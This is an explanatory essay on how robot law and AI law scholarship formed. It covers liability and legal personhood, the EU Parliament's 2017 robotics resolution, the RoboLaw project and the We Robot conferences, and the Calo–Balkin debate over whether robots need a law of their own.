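# How robot law and AI law scholarship formed and what it contributed to AI safety regulation

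## What robot law is, and the legal ideas it works with

Robot law is legal scholarship on robots and other machines that act with some independence. Scattered writings go back to the 1970s, but a field with its own conferences, research projects and books formed only from about 2010, in North America and Europe. Its scholars asked whether existing law could handle such machines and what should change if it could not. Their work became widely known after 16 February 2017, when the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics and raised the idea that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons". The European Union has since passed the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, and rewritten its rules on defective products. How much the scholarship influenced those laws is disputed, and the answer depends on some basic legal ideas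 and on what counts as evidence of influence.

Suppose a hospital buys a wheeled robot that carries linen and medicines between wards and adjusts its routes and speed based on experience. Over some months it learns that one corridor is nearly always empty after eight in the evening, and it starts taking the corner there fast. One night it knocks down a visitor standing behind the corner, and she breaks a hip. No engineer wrote an instruction to speed up at that corner, and nobody at the hospital knew that the robot had started to do so.

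A lawyer will want to know who pays for the hip injury, who should have prevented the accident, and whether the robot is legally a tool like a trolley, something closer to an employee, or something new. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the resolution just mentioned, raises all of these questions. The Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less sense it makes to treat it as a simple tool in someone's hands, and it questioned whether the law needed a new category. It described a "smart robot" as a machine that gains autonomy through sensors or exchange of data, adapts its behaviour to its surroundings, has at least some physical form and is not alive. The robot could also learn from experience, but did not have to. The hospital robot fits this description, while a program with no body seems to fall outside it.

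### Who pays, and who should have prevented it

Under fault liability, people pay for harm only if they were careless or meant to cause it. A cyclist who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian has to pay, but one who is riding carefully and hits someone leaping out from behind a van does not. The same test applies to robots, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of RoboLaw, an EU-funded research project on regulating robotics (CORDIS is the EU's public record of such research). A robot's maker, owner or user may be liable if they could have foreseen and avoided what it did. The injured visitor would therefore need to show that one of them should have expected the robot to pick up its habit.

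Strict liability does not depend on fault. In many countries, the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable if it bites someone, even if the keeper had fenced it in well. The claimant has to prove the damage and that the animal caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A robot's owner might be liable in the same way if a court classed the robot as a dangerous object, though it is far from obvious that a robotic linen cart would qualify.

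Product liability is a form of strict liability that falls on producers. If a new toaster catches fire because of bad wiring, the manufacturer pays for the burnt kitchen even if its quality control was excellent. The EU has had such a rule since 1985, under a directive that required the injured person to prove the damage, the defect, and that the defect caused the damage. The defect is the hard part for the visitor to prove, because the robot was doing what its makers built it to do, which was to learn. But the visitor's lawyer could argue that a hospital robot free to learn to speed round blind corners was badly designed from the day of sale. Members of the European Parliament were therefore too quick to conclude in 2017 that the directive could not cover robots that learn from their own experience and behave unforeseeably as a result.

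Proof is difficult under all of these rules. According to CORDIS, damage may come from the hardware, the self-learning software, the sensors, the surroundings or some mixture of them, and a claimant may struggle to connect it to any one person's conduct. Some scholars go further and speak of a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which no human can fairly be blamed. The RoboLaw researchers were more cautious and saw a trade-off for legislators. Heavy liability should make robots safer and easier for the public to accept, but it may slow their introduction, and in health care or transport that delay also harms people.

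Liability law deals with the visitor's claim after she has fallen. EU product-safety law applies earlier, setting requirements that a product must meet, and be checked against, before anyone may sell it. Such rules covered factory robots long before robot law existed. But factory robots work in controlled spaces among trained people, whereas service robots in hospitals and homes meet untrained people who behave unpredictably. The RoboLaw researchers concluded that moving robots out of factories would require a new wave of safety regulation.

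### What kind of thing the robot is

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Humans have it, and so do companies, though nobody supposes that companies have minds. If a bakery run as a company fails to pay for its flour, the miller can sue the company, but the shareholders' own savings are normally safe. *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992) took the standard definition from the American jurist John Chipman Gray, who wrote that a person in the technical sense is "a subject of legal rights and duties". These rights and duties differ from one kind of person to another, but they usually include owning property, suing and being sued.

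Legal personality has extended beyond companies. Solum's examples include the temples of ancient Rome, ships that a maritime court can find "guilty", and a family idol in India for which a court appointed a lawyer in a dispute about its custody. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, adds a river in New Zealand and the ecosystem of Ecuador, and separates two kinds of reason for granting the status. An instrumental reason is that personality is useful, as it is for companies, where it simplifies trade and makes clear who owes what. An inherent reason is that the entity deserves recognition for its own sake. The two are easy to confuse in discussions of robots as persons. A lawyer may want the hospital robot to have a bank account so that it can pay the visitor, without having any view on whether the robot has feelings.

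Robots were not legal persons in any of the countries that the RoboLaw researchers studied. The law treated them as tools and attributed their acts to humans. Legislators could change that, since the law decides who counts as a person, but the researchers pointed out practical obstacles. Companies, which are legal persons, have to register and have property. A register of robots is easy to imagine, but it is harder to work out how a robot would have property and who would speak for it in court.

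### Writing before 2010

According to Solum, Christopher Stone was the first legal thinker to ask whether computers might have rights, in a footnote to a 1972 essay on whether trees should be able to go to court. Lehman-Wilzig (1981) approached the subject through crime. *Frankenstein unbound* sorts the harmful behaviour of intelligent machines into four categories, with examples from cybernetics and science fiction, and then examines existing legal categories for principles that a future law could build on.

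Solum's article was the first careful treatment of AI and legal personality. It replaces the philosophical question of whether a machine can think with two that a court might face: whether a program could serve as a trustee, managing money for someone else's benefit, and whether it could claim constitutional rights. Solum acknowledged that no program of the time justified a serious judicial inquiry.

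Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a way to pay for damage caused by interacting programs. Karnow, a San Francisco lawyer and former federal prosecutor, had presented a summary at the DEFCON hacker convention the year before. The article considers programs from many authors, running on many machines, that combine to book flights or direct aircraft. Karnow argued that fault liability fails when such a combination does damage, because no human could have foreseen that type of harm. A judge also cannot pick out a "proximate cause", the one cause among many to which the law attaches responsibility, because the programs involved change from moment to moment. Karnow therefore proposed a "Turing Registry". Developers would submit a program for inspection and pay a premium that rose with its intelligence and the range of systems it could affect. The Registry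 would insert an encrypted certificate, and airlines or hotels would admit only certified programs. If a certified program was in fact involved in some damage, the Registry would pay, regardless of fault or proximate cause.

Much other writing from the 1980s onwards concerned software agents, programs that buy, sell or negotiate for a user. The question was whether a contract exists when no human has read its terms. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for American states, makes such contracts valid without making the programs legal persons. Chesterman compares the result to a slip of the pen, which binds the writer and not the pen. In 2017 the European Parliament nevertheless held that the traditional rules of contract did not apply where machines could choose their counterparties and negotiate terms.

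The field usually called "artificial intelligence and law" is older than robot law and studies AI as a tool for legal reasoning. Its researchers build programs that apply statutes or argue from precedents, and by 1992 Solum could list several books on expert systems in law. Robot law, by contrast, is about how the law should treat machines. Researchers in the older field had found that vague or open-ended legal rules are very hard to write into code, which gives robot law scholars a reason to doubt that a robot can simply be programmed to obey the law.

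The RoboLaw researchers later called many of these early investigations "sketchy", because robots were still closer to fiction than to fact, and complained that the studies neither proposed concrete rules nor applied to actual legal systems. This criticism may be fair to the literature as a whole, though the researchers were also presenting their own project as the first in-depth study. It is unfair to the best of these studies, since Solum drew closely on American trust law and Karnow's proposal for a registry was very concrete.

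### How the EU makes law

A scholar who wants to change EU law has to reach the right institution. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can amend the proposal, and both must approve it. According to the European Parliament's guide to the procedure, a proposal can have up to three readings, although in the parliamentary term that ended in 2024 the two sides agreed on every file by an early stage of the second. Within Parliament, a committee handles each proposal and appoints one member, the rapporteur, to draft its report and lead the negotiations. The resulting law is normally a regulation, which applies directly throughout the EU, or a directive, which each member state has to write into its own law.

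Parliament cannot ordinarily start this process, but it can request a proposal from the Commission. Article 225 of EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) requires a majority of all its members for such a request, today 361 of 720. If the Commission does not make a proposal, it only has to give its reasons. The 2017 resolution was a request of this kind, and it did not bind robot makers or anyone else.

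Members of the European Parliament complained that from 2011 to 2019 the Commission failed to answer most such requests with an appropriate proposal, according to a resolution summarised in the Parliament's *Parliament’s right of initiative*. In March 2026 they approved a revised agreement with the Commission that improves the follow-up to requests, according to the Parliament's *A new agreement for relations between Parliament and the Commission*. The Commission can also withdraw a proposal it has already made, as it did with the AI Liability Directive, a draft law on compensation for harm involving AI. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission was defending that withdrawal against members who wanted the draft revived, so the question of who pays when an AI system does harm is still politically contested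 in the EU.

### Telling borrowing from resemblance

An idea may appear in a law journal in one decade and in a statute in the next without the journal having influenced the statute. Four kinds of evidence help show influence: copied wording, a citation, people who worked on both texts, and timing. Timing is the weakest, because a statute's sources all predate it, but so do many texts that had no influence on it.

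The 2017 resolution matches RoboLaw's wording too closely to have been drafted independently. Someone writing for Parliament worked from RoboLaw's text or from another text descended from it. The RoboLaw summary says that robots cannot themselves be liable "for acts or omissions that cause damage to third parties", and the resolution uses the same ten words in its account of current law. Both texts then discuss, in the same order, harm traceable to a human, whether that human could have foreseen and avoided it, and strict liability. Elsewhere, both contain the sentence "there are no legal provisions that specifically apply to robotics", each time in a passage on intellectual property, where a reader would hardly expect it.

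The resolution opens with a list of the documents Parliament took into account. The list includes the 1985 product liability directive and a study for Parliament's own technology assessment panel, but not RoboLaw, so a search for citations alone would have missed the link. The copied passages describe the law as it stood, so they show that Parliament's drafters used the project's research but not whether the project persuaded anyone to propose anything. Evidence about people is often better for showing that, for example evidence that a scholar advised the committee or later helped to write the Commission's text.

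Resemblance without such a trace is weak evidence of influence, as Karnow's registry shows. In 2017 Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, a compensation fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. Karnow had written about "electronic personalities" in 1994 and proposed registration, risk-based premiums and guaranteed compensation in 1996. But Parliament's members named motor insurance as their model, and Karnow had also used car insurance as an analogy, so both would have arrived at registers and premiums without one borrowing from the other.

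Technology laws and the scholarship about them often draw on the same older law. Machinery safety rules applied to robots well before 2010, and data protection law already required transparency and security from anyone whose machines processed personal information. When a later AI law requires safe design or clear information for users, the first place to look for the source of that requirement is therefore this older law, which Commission officials knew well and robot law scholars had also used. But ideas also pass through conversations, seminars and unpublished drafts, so the scholarship may have influenced a law even if nobody can document the link.

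## How the field formed: conferences, funded projects and books, 2010 to 2016

The articles by Solum, Karnow and others did not yet make a field. Researchers on RoboLaw, a European project, found the literature on law and robots "still quite fragmentary", in Europe and elsewhere, according to CORDIS. In 2012 the subject gained a regular conference and a research budget. That April, legal scholars from the United States and Canada met engineers in Miami for the first We Robot, a conference on robots and law that still takes place. RoboLaw began work the same year with money from the European Commission. The Miami organisers wanted to set a research agenda, while the RoboLaw researchers had promised the Commission a set of guidelines. This explains much of the difference between what the two groups wrote.

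### We Robot

A. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, chaired the first We Robot meeting. He came to robots from internet law, having written on privacy, cryptography and internet governance. Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa also came from internet law, and his subjects included digital copyright and automated commerce, according to We Robot's 2016 speaker biographies. Wendy Grossman, a journalist who has covered nearly every edition, names Froomkin, Kerr and Ryan Calo as the co-founders in net.wars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026). The conference history in the University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot* credits only Froomkin.

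The university's press release, which Froomkin reposted on a blog (*Monthly Archives*, 2012), called robots "the next Internet", except that they can injure people. Froomkin compared a robot to "an iPhone with a corkscrew and a chainsaw attached". The plan was for designers and policymakers to think about the problems together while designs were still easy to change. Froomkin expected early design changes to avoid some problems and small changes in the law to deal with others, but also expected some real conflicts between what robots might do and the values behind existing policy. The hospital robot that knocked down a visitor could have been one of the easier problems. An engineer who knows that a court will ask why the robot sped up can build in a log from the start, which is much cheaper than adding one to robots already in service.

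At We Robot, unlike at most academic conferences, a discussant presents each paper instead of its author. Calo (2011) explained the format in *We Robot*, the first call for papers. The discussant introduces and criticises the paper in at most ten minutes, the author has five minutes to reply, and everyone then discusses it for the rest of the session. The audience has to read the papers in advance. Engineers with a prototype or a work in progress present it themselves and may simply describe it. Most of the 2012 sessions began with the discussant, according to the video archive of We Robot. Authors cannot make up for an unclear paper with a good talk, but the format suits a mixed audience, because a lawyer whose argument makes no sense to a roboticist is likely to find out early in the session.

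The programme of We Robot (2012) lists twelve papers and three presentations of technical or unfinished work over a weekend. The opening paper was "How Should the Law Think About Robots?" by Neil Richards, a law professor, and William Smart, a roboticist. Lisa Shay and colleagues followed with a paper on automated law enforcement, and F. Patrick Hubbard with one on liability for physical injuries. A panel on social issues included Kate Darling on legal protection for social robots, Sinziana Gutiu on sex robots and consent, and Kristen Thomasen on whether interrogation by robots would be constitutional. On Sunday, Jason Millar and Kerr discussed robots that outperform human experts, and AJung Moon and colleagues described an online community for robot ethics. Four of the twelve papers were about military robots and, judging by the titles, only Hubbard's was mainly about who pays when a robot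 injures someone.

Sponsors helped to pay for the meetings. Laurie Silvers, president of Hollywood Media Corp. and a trustee of the university, was given five minutes to speak as the sponsor in 2012. By 2014 the conference had several sponsorship levels. We Robot's *Sponsors* lists Hollywood Media Corp. at $15,000 or more, Microsoft at $5,000 or more and Google at $1,000 or more. These sums could support an annual conference but not a team of researchers, so authors needed other funding for their research, usually from a university.

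The second conference, at Stanford in 2013, had the subtitle "Getting Down To Business". Boing Boing's *Call for papers* (2012) reproduced Calo's request for papers on robots with immediate commercial prospects, including drones, driverless cars and surgical robots. The conference then moved between law schools. It returned to Miami in 2014 and 2016, and was held at the University of Washington in 2015 and Yale in 2017.

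### The first books

In 2016 Calo, Froomkin and Kerr published *Robot Law*, a collection of fourteen chapters. In a media advisory at the time, preserved on Froomkin's blog (*Monthly Archives*, 2016), Kerr said that robots were about to create social challenges "that law is currently ill-equipped to address". Much of the book came out of the first conference, held in Miami in 2012. A comparison with the conference programme shows that nine chapters take up work their authors had presented there, including those by Richards and Smart, Hubbard, Darling, Gutiu and Thomasen.

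Sousa e Silva (2016), reviewing the book in *Robot Law*, called it a most important contribution to a field "still in its infancy" and noted how heavily it drew on sociology, ethics and psychology. In one chapter, Millar and Kerr consider a robot that gives better medical advice than a doctor. There might be a duty to follow its advice, but if the patient comes to harm, nobody may be able to reconstruct how the robot reached it. They expect doctors and robots to work side by side at first, and examine what should happen when the two disagree. Another chapter describes an attempt to turn New York State's traffic law into computer code. The code worked well enough, but a machine applying it might ignore an unexpected circumstance that a police officer would take into account. Karnow, who had proposed the Turing Registry twenty years earlier, returns to the problem of foreseeability. Karnow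 now suggests programming robots with "common sense", meaning the general knowledge and beliefs that most people in a culture share, and letting them check and correct what they believe. Karnow adds that people who spend more time around robots will become better at predicting them.

Sousa e Silva mentions two European books that preceded *Robot Law*, *The Laws of Robots* (2013) by Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin and *Droit des robots* (2015) by the French lawyers Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan. Pagallo's subtitle, "Crimes, Contracts, and Torts", lists three basic branches of law (torts are civil wrongs such as negligence). In *Et si les robots recevaient une personnalité morale ?* (2015), Alain Bensoussan called for a new legal category for robots, separate from humans, things and animals. *Robot Law*, an American collection, drew on four years of discussion at We Robot.

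### The suggestion for a green paper

At the end of 2012 euRobotics, an EU-funded project to coordinate Europe's robotics companies and laboratories, published a suggestion for a green paper on legal issues in robotics. The European Commission uses green papers to open public discussions that may lead to laws. Lawyers at a research centre in Würzburg helped develop the suggestion, according to the AI and Robot Law Research Centre's *Suggestion for a green paper on the legal framework for robotics* (2013). The suggestion had no official status, but it put legal questions about robots into a form that Commission officials would recognise.

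The suggestion also attracted criticism from Rommetveit, Strand and colleagues in *Policy recommendations*, written for EPINET, another EU-funded project, which examined how Europe was assessing the social effects of new technology. They objected to the suggestion's stated goal, to "avoid ethical, legal and societal issues becoming barriers", because they thought it put the machines first and treated social questions as obstacles to remove, when robotics ought to serve them. They found RoboLaw's approach more human-centred because it started from democracy and human rights. They also worried that lawyers in such projects generally had to rely on roboticists as their main source on what robots would soon be able to do, which pushed legal work towards speculation.

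RoboLaw was also fairly close to industry, though the two documents do differ in their language. It began with a request from researchers and manufacturers who said they could not judge their own legal risks. Meanwhile, Paolo Dario, a roboticist at the Pisa institute that coordinated RoboLaw, was urging officials to support a European "robolaw". The slides for his talk at the German economics ministry, *Autonomous Systems and Robot Companions* (Dario, 2012), present the legal framework together with a bid for EU research money for companion robots.

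Competition with Asia was part of the RoboLaw researchers' case for European rules on robots. Japan had opened a special zone in Fukuoka in 2003 where developers could test robots in public places, and South Korea had passed an act to promote intelligent robots in 2008. Both measures were meant to help an industry grow, and neither settled who should pay for accidents or whether a robot could be a legal person. The researchers warned that if Europe blocked a robot as unsafe, it might arrive anyway, built to the standards and values of countries such as China or South Korea. They concluded that Europe needed good rules early, for the sake of its industry as well as its citizens.

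### RoboLaw

RoboLaw ran from 2012 to 2014 on a budget of about €1.9 million, of which the Commission paid €1.4 million (Siegel 2014, *Robot jurisprudence*). Erica Palmerini, a professor of private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, coordinated lawyers, philosophers and engineers from her own university and others, including Tilburg in the Netherlands and Munich and Berlin in Germany. In November 2012, *European robotics law* (Heller 2012) described the project's main intended outcome as a "White Book on Regulating Robotics", with regulatory guidelines for the Commission.

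The researchers first surveyed existing law. Since they found no rules written specifically for robots in the countries they examined, they arranged the survey under five themes:

- health, safety, consumer and environmental rules
- liability
- intellectual property
- privacy and data protection
- the capacity to perform legal transactions, such as making a contract

The researchers saw few problems with protecting robots as intellectual property, because patents and trade marks protect a robot much as they protect any other invention. Works created by a robot were more difficult, because the United Kingdom had legislation that favoured protecting computer-generated works, while other countries seemed to deny them protection. On privacy, the researchers thought that a robot's owner could usually comply with the law, for instance by encrypting data and restricting access. But it might be unclear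 on whose behalf a highly autonomous device was collecting data, and it would be hard to inform people or obtain their consent through a small device with no screen. On safety, they found that many sets of rules could apply to a single robot over its life, from limits on hazardous substances to rules on the disposal of electronic waste. They recommended further study of the gaps and conflicts between these rules.

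The team then carried out four case studies, on automated cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots. Andrea Bertolini, one of the Pisa lawyers, described the method in Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014). In each case, engineers explained how the technology worked, ethicists identified what was at stake, and lawyers asked what incentives the current rules created and whether other rules would do better. Each study ended with recommendations that a legislator could use. The team chose technologies for their novelty, social impact and relevance, but also because its own engineers knew about them. It left out drones for this reason. It also left out military robots, whose political implications Bertolini called complex.

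The Tilburg team, which studied automated cars, concluded that safety matters greatly but that a society may sometimes put other values first, such as privacy, equality, freedom or even the pleasure of driving. The team thought that product liability might well discourage manufacturers from selling automated cars at all, but it wanted to keep that liability and looked to insurance to soften the effect. It was particularly interested in Sweden's first-party insurance system, under which injured people claim from the insurer of the car they were in and need not pursue whoever caused the accident.

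For surgical robots, the Pisa and Munich researchers concentrated on the da Vinci system, which lets a surgeon operate through robotic arms. European law already regulated the machine's safety and performance, but not the surgeon's ability to use it. In perhaps the project's most practical recommendation, the researchers proposed special training for surgeons, with a European certificate for those who passed a final exam.

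The Pisa team feared that few companies would develop advanced robotic prostheses under product liability, because the market would be small at first and the possible claims large and uncertain. Private insurers might not want to cover the risk either. The team therefore looked for ways to compensate injured people without holding the producer liable in every case. Bertolini found a legal argument for this favourable treatment in the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. But people with disabilities would also be the first to suffer from a badly made prosthesis, so the team treated the safety of the device and the compensation of its victims as separate problems.

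The last case study, also from Pisa, dealt with robots that help elderly and disabled people to eat, bathe or remember their medicine. Such robots could make people more independent or more isolated, and experts, care associations and the public disagreed about which was more likely. The Pisa team examined safety, liability, public acceptance and the danger to people's dignity. For practical reasons, Bertolini mentioned legal personhood, on the model of companies, as one possible solution, but only for robot companions.

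The researchers also consulted groups outside the universities, including insurers, car companies, trade unions, surgeons and associations of self-described cyborgs. They sent out questionnaires, held meetings in Reading in June 2013, Munich in October 2013 and Pisa in January 2014, and used what they heard in their recommendations.

The consortium released its *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* on 22 September 2014 and presented them two days later at a session on legal affairs in the European Parliament. The guidelines run to more than two hundred pages and are addressed to European and national regulators, according to Lexing's *RoboLaw* (2015). The researchers argued that some robots needed new, narrow rules and that a sensible adaptation of current law would be enough for many others. They advised against a general code for robots.

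### How the setting shaped the work

The two groups disagreed about whether to define a robot. Richards and Smart opened both the Miami conference and the 2016 collection with a discussion of what a robot is and which metaphors lawyers should use for it. The RoboLaw team thought a single definition would serve no purpose. Bertolini pointed out that the word comes from science fiction and covers machines as different as a vacuum cleaner and an artificial leg. Both choices made sense, because a scholar with a general theory of robots has to say what it covers, while a legislator who wants more people to have good prostheses doesn't need to define robots.

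Their topics differed in a similar way. A third of the papers at the first We Robot were about military robots, but none of RoboLaw's case studies were. Liability was the main subject of one paper in Miami, while RoboLaw examined it in all four case studies, because legislators can change liability rules and the Commission was concerned about their effect on industry. The American authors could also raise a problem without proposing a solution. In *Robot Law*, Kerr and Katie Szilagyi call for an international agreement on killer robots but, as Sousa e Silva remarks, have no strong opinion on what it should contain. RoboLaw had promised guidelines, so it could hardly have ended its study of surgical robots without specific recommendations.

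The Americans and the Europeans both wrote theory as well as policy proposals. Diana Marina Cooper's chapter in *Robot Law* drafts a licence for robots whose hardware or software anyone may modify, and combines it with legal immunity for their makers and compulsory insurance for their owners. This is as concrete as anything from the RoboLaw project in Pisa. Peter Asaro's chapter argues for laws that would prohibit autonomous weapons in advance. The RoboLaw researchers produced sixteen journal articles and four edited books during the project. *Regulatory challenges of robotics*, a later article by Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues (2017), discusses general dilemmas, such as how to encourage innovation while protecting fundamental rights. The two groups differed mainly in what their funders required. Anyone at We Robot could propose a law, but every RoboLaw case study had to end with advice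 to legislators, which gave European politicians a text they could use.

### We Robot after 2016

The conference gradually shifted its focus from robots to AI more generally. In Grossman's account, speakers in 2019 saw less immediate danger in robots than in AI, which one described as a "pile of math that does some stuff". By 2022 speakers were calling robots "sociotechnical systems", a term that includes the people and organisations around the machine. Ottawa hosted the 2020 meeting online, and Boston University and the MIT Media Lab jointly held the 2023 meeting.

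Sources disagree about whether We Robot met in 2024. The Miami law school lists a "We Robot Europe" for that year, but net.wars records no conference, because the organisers were moving the event from September back to April. The organisers' numbering supports net.wars. The call for papers for the 2026 meeting (We Robot, 2025) counts that meeting as the fourteenth annual conference, which is correct only if there was none in 2024. The thirteenth was at the University of Windsor in Ontario in 2025.

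In May 2025 Calo, Froomkin and Thomasen published a second volume of *Robot Law*, again mostly by We Robot contributors, according to the University of Miami's *Professor A. Michael Froomkin edits second volume of Robot Law* (2025). Holohan (2025) observes in *Robot Law*, a review of the second volume, that the first dealt with more foundational questions. The second is about the problems of robots that are already part of everyday life.

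We Robot came to Europe in April 2026, when the Robotics and AI Law Society hosted it in Berlin. The first paper in the programme (We Robot 2026) applied the risk categories of the EU AI Act to robots used for public safety. Calo and Veronica Paternolli presented a paper on negligence and AI agents in a session on safety and audits. Pagallo co-authored a paper on robots and environmental law, and Giovanni Sartor of the University of Bologna served on the programme committee. Scholars from both sides of the Atlantic were now working within one conference. The next meeting will be at Oxford in April 2027, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *We Robot 2027*.

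## Whether robots need a law of their own

We Robot and the collection that grew out of it were based on the idea that lawyers gain something by studying robots as a single subject, instead of leaving driverless cars to traffic lawyers and surgical robots to medical lawyers. Some scholars went further and argued that robots differ enough from earlier technology to call for systematic change in the law. This view, robotic exceptionalism, became the subject of the field's main theoretical dispute. Lawyers had much the same argument about the internet in the 1990s, and both sides of the robot dispute drew on it.

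### The law of the horse

In the mid-1990s Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a University of Chicago conference on cyberlaw, the law of the internet, that their field was not really a subject of its own. Easterbrook (1996), in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, recalled a former dean of the law school who was proud that it offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Courts decide many cases about horses, including disputes over sales, racing, veterinary care and injuries from kicks. But Easterbrook argued that a student who had read every case about kicks would still not understand the law of injuries, and that even someone planning to go into the horse trade would do better to study property, contracts and torts.

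Easterbrook also thought that lawyers' beliefs about computers were probably false. The law had not even settled how much a researcher may photocopy, so it was unlikely to find the right rules for a technology that was changing much faster. He recommended developing a sound law of intellectual property and then applying it to networks. Yet he also suggested that each computer file could carry instructions about copying and payment, so that the transaction would happen automatically. This suggestion fits badly with his advice, because it depends on knowing what computers can do easily, and a lawyer who had studied only general property law would be unlikely to think of it.

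Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who had been in the room, published the best-known reply, *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999). He argued that lawyers can learn something about regulation in general from the internet. Four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, prices and "architecture", meaning the way the physical world or a computer system is built. A rule against selling pornography to children worked in shops, where the shopkeeper could see that a customer was a child, but failed online because websites in the 1990s had no way to detect this. But programmers could change the websites, and governments could push them to. Lessig wrote that "Cyberspace has no nature", meaning that people can always redesign it.

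Lessig's four constraints also apply to the hospital robot that learned to speed round a corner. A legislator could set a speed limit, nurses could complain, an insurer could raise the premium, or the maker could build in a limiter that the robot cannot learn to override. A specialist in accident law might overlook the limiter, which is a good reason for lawyers to study robots alongside engineers, but it does not show that the law has to change.

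### Calo's three qualities

Ryan Calo, a founder of We Robot, tried to show that robots do need a law of their own. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo 2015) describes a robot as something that, to at least some degree, senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world. A laptop with a camera is not a robot by this definition because it does not act on the world, and neither is a remote-controlled car, because the person holding the controls does the processing. Calo left out conscious machines and considered only robots that were already on sale or close to it. He argued that these robots had three qualities that would cause trouble for the law, especially in combination.

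Embodiment means that software can now do physical harm. American courts and Congress had protected the computer industry from most liability while only information was at stake. A writer whose word processor freezes and destroys a manuscript normally cannot recover damages, because a legal doctrine bars claims for purely economic loss. Congress also shielded websites from liability for what their users post. Robots run on the same kind of software, often written by many people and impossible to test completely. But robots can injure people, and the economic loss doctrine does not bar claims for physical injury.

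Calo found a related gap with 3D printers, which are closely related to robots. American product liability applies to businesses that sell tangible goods. If someone prints a toothbrush at home from a company's design and it cuts their gums, the company has sold them only a file, which may not count as a product at all. American courts had already refused to treat the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia as a product when it was wrong about which mushrooms were poisonous.

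Calo used "emergence" to mean useful behaviour that nobody predicted, as when ants following simple rules accomplish something complicated. Calo preferred the term to "autonomy", which suggests that the machine decides for itself. Engineers want emergence because a robot that finds its own solutions needs less programming. But it may create a responsibility gap in law, both in claims for damages and in criminal cases, since most crimes depend on what a person intended or knew.

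Emergence also weakens a rule that helps claimants who cannot prove exactly what went wrong. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window and hits a passer-by, a court will presume carelessness, because such accidents do not normally happen when a warehouse is well run. But the claimant must show that the warehouse operator had exclusive control of the barrel. Calo imagines a hospital where several robots, with hardware and software from different firms, help to diagnose and treat a patient. A patient injured there may be unable to show that anyone had exclusive control of what caused the injury.

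Social valence is people's tendency to respond to robots as if they were alive. In experiments by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues, people attributed mental states to robots and hesitated to cause them discomfort, though they did not consider them alive. An American soldier in Iraq ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a bomb-disposal robot. American law will compensate a person injured while rescuing another person, but not one injured while rescuing a possession, even a pet. Calo asks whether that rule is still fair when a manufacturer can predict, and may even encourage, the attachment. Social valence could also affect lawsuits. In a Stanford study, people who worked through a robot gave it more of the blame for failure when it looked more human. Calo suggests that makers of surgical robots might therefore ask hospitals not to name the machines, so that patients are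 less likely to think of suing the manufacturer.

Calo inferred a moderate exceptionalism from these problems. A technology is exceptional if bringing it into ordinary life requires systematic change to laws or institutions to preserve the existing balance of values, or to replace it where necessary. A few new statutes, such as those that dozens of American states had passed on drones or driverless cars by 2015, are not enough, but the technology does not have to overturn the legal order either. The railways, which helped to make negligence the ordinary test of liability for accidents, would qualify. For robots, Calo expected courts to rely less on foreseeability and more on keeping risk at a tolerable level, as financial and environmental regulators do. Legislators might create a minor offence of deploying a machine capable of a certain harm if it then causes that harm. Calo also foresaw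 a legal category halfway between person and object, and a federal commission for robotics.

Calo's argument is strongest where it shows how an existing rule would fail, as with exclusive control. The prediction of systematic change is less secure, because most of the examples are hypothetical and courts might deal with them by adjusting one doctrine at a time. Under Calo's definition, that would not make robots exceptional.

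### Balkin's reply

In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, admired Calo's account of the problems but rejected the method of looking for a technology's essential qualities. He pointed out that thirty years earlier, people might have said that making calls away from home was essential to a mobile phone, but now they use it mostly for other things. An observer of the internet in 1991 might have picked out anonymity and the ease of crossing borders. By 1999 it was clear that the internet was less anonymous than people had thought, and that states could control more of its traffic. As people keep finding new uses for a technology, the features that matter to lawyers change.

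Embodiment was the easiest of the three qualities to challenge. Balkin observed that computers have always had bodies, and that a dropped laptop can break someone's toe. Physical injury by software stands out to American lawyers because American judges and legislators have limited liability for the other harms it causes. A robot would look less remarkable in a country whose courts compensated people as readily for a lost manuscript as for a broken hip. Software can also do harm without physical contact, as when trading programs destabilise a securities market.

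Balkin also used the idea of emergence, but explained it differently. A robot may surprise people because it learns, but also because its software has many layers and authors and changes with every update. The owner, the operator, the retailer and the designers of the hardware, the operating system and the applications might all bear some responsibility for an accident. Machines were a long way from having rights or duties, so the law had to decide how to divide these among humans. Balkin expected people to be opportunistic about this. For example, the maker of a hospital delivery robot will probably advertise its clever design if the robot discovers a faster route, but say that no one could have foreseen the accident if it breaks a visitor's hip on the way.

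Balkin proposed the "substitution effect" in place of social valence. People let a robot stand in for a human or an animal for certain purposes, and stop doing so when it suits them. They sometimes hardly notice, as when a patient blames the surgical robot for a botched operation. But a government may deliberately choose robot soldiers because they leave no grieving families, and an employer may choose robot workers because they do not join unions. The robot then serves as a "special-purpose" human being and draws attention away from the people who deployed it. Balkin's concept is broader than Calo's because it includes harm to people who feel nothing for the machine, such as the workers it replaces.

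Balkin is right about embodiment, but otherwise he and Calo disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Calo too defined an exceptional technology by its effect on existing law, so whether robots need a law of their own depends on the law as well as on the machine. They differ more on what the subject covers. Calo required robots to act on the world, although he was willing to include a projected human figure that talks to visitors and orders takeaway food. Balkin saw no sharp line between robots and AI and expected the distinction to blur further.

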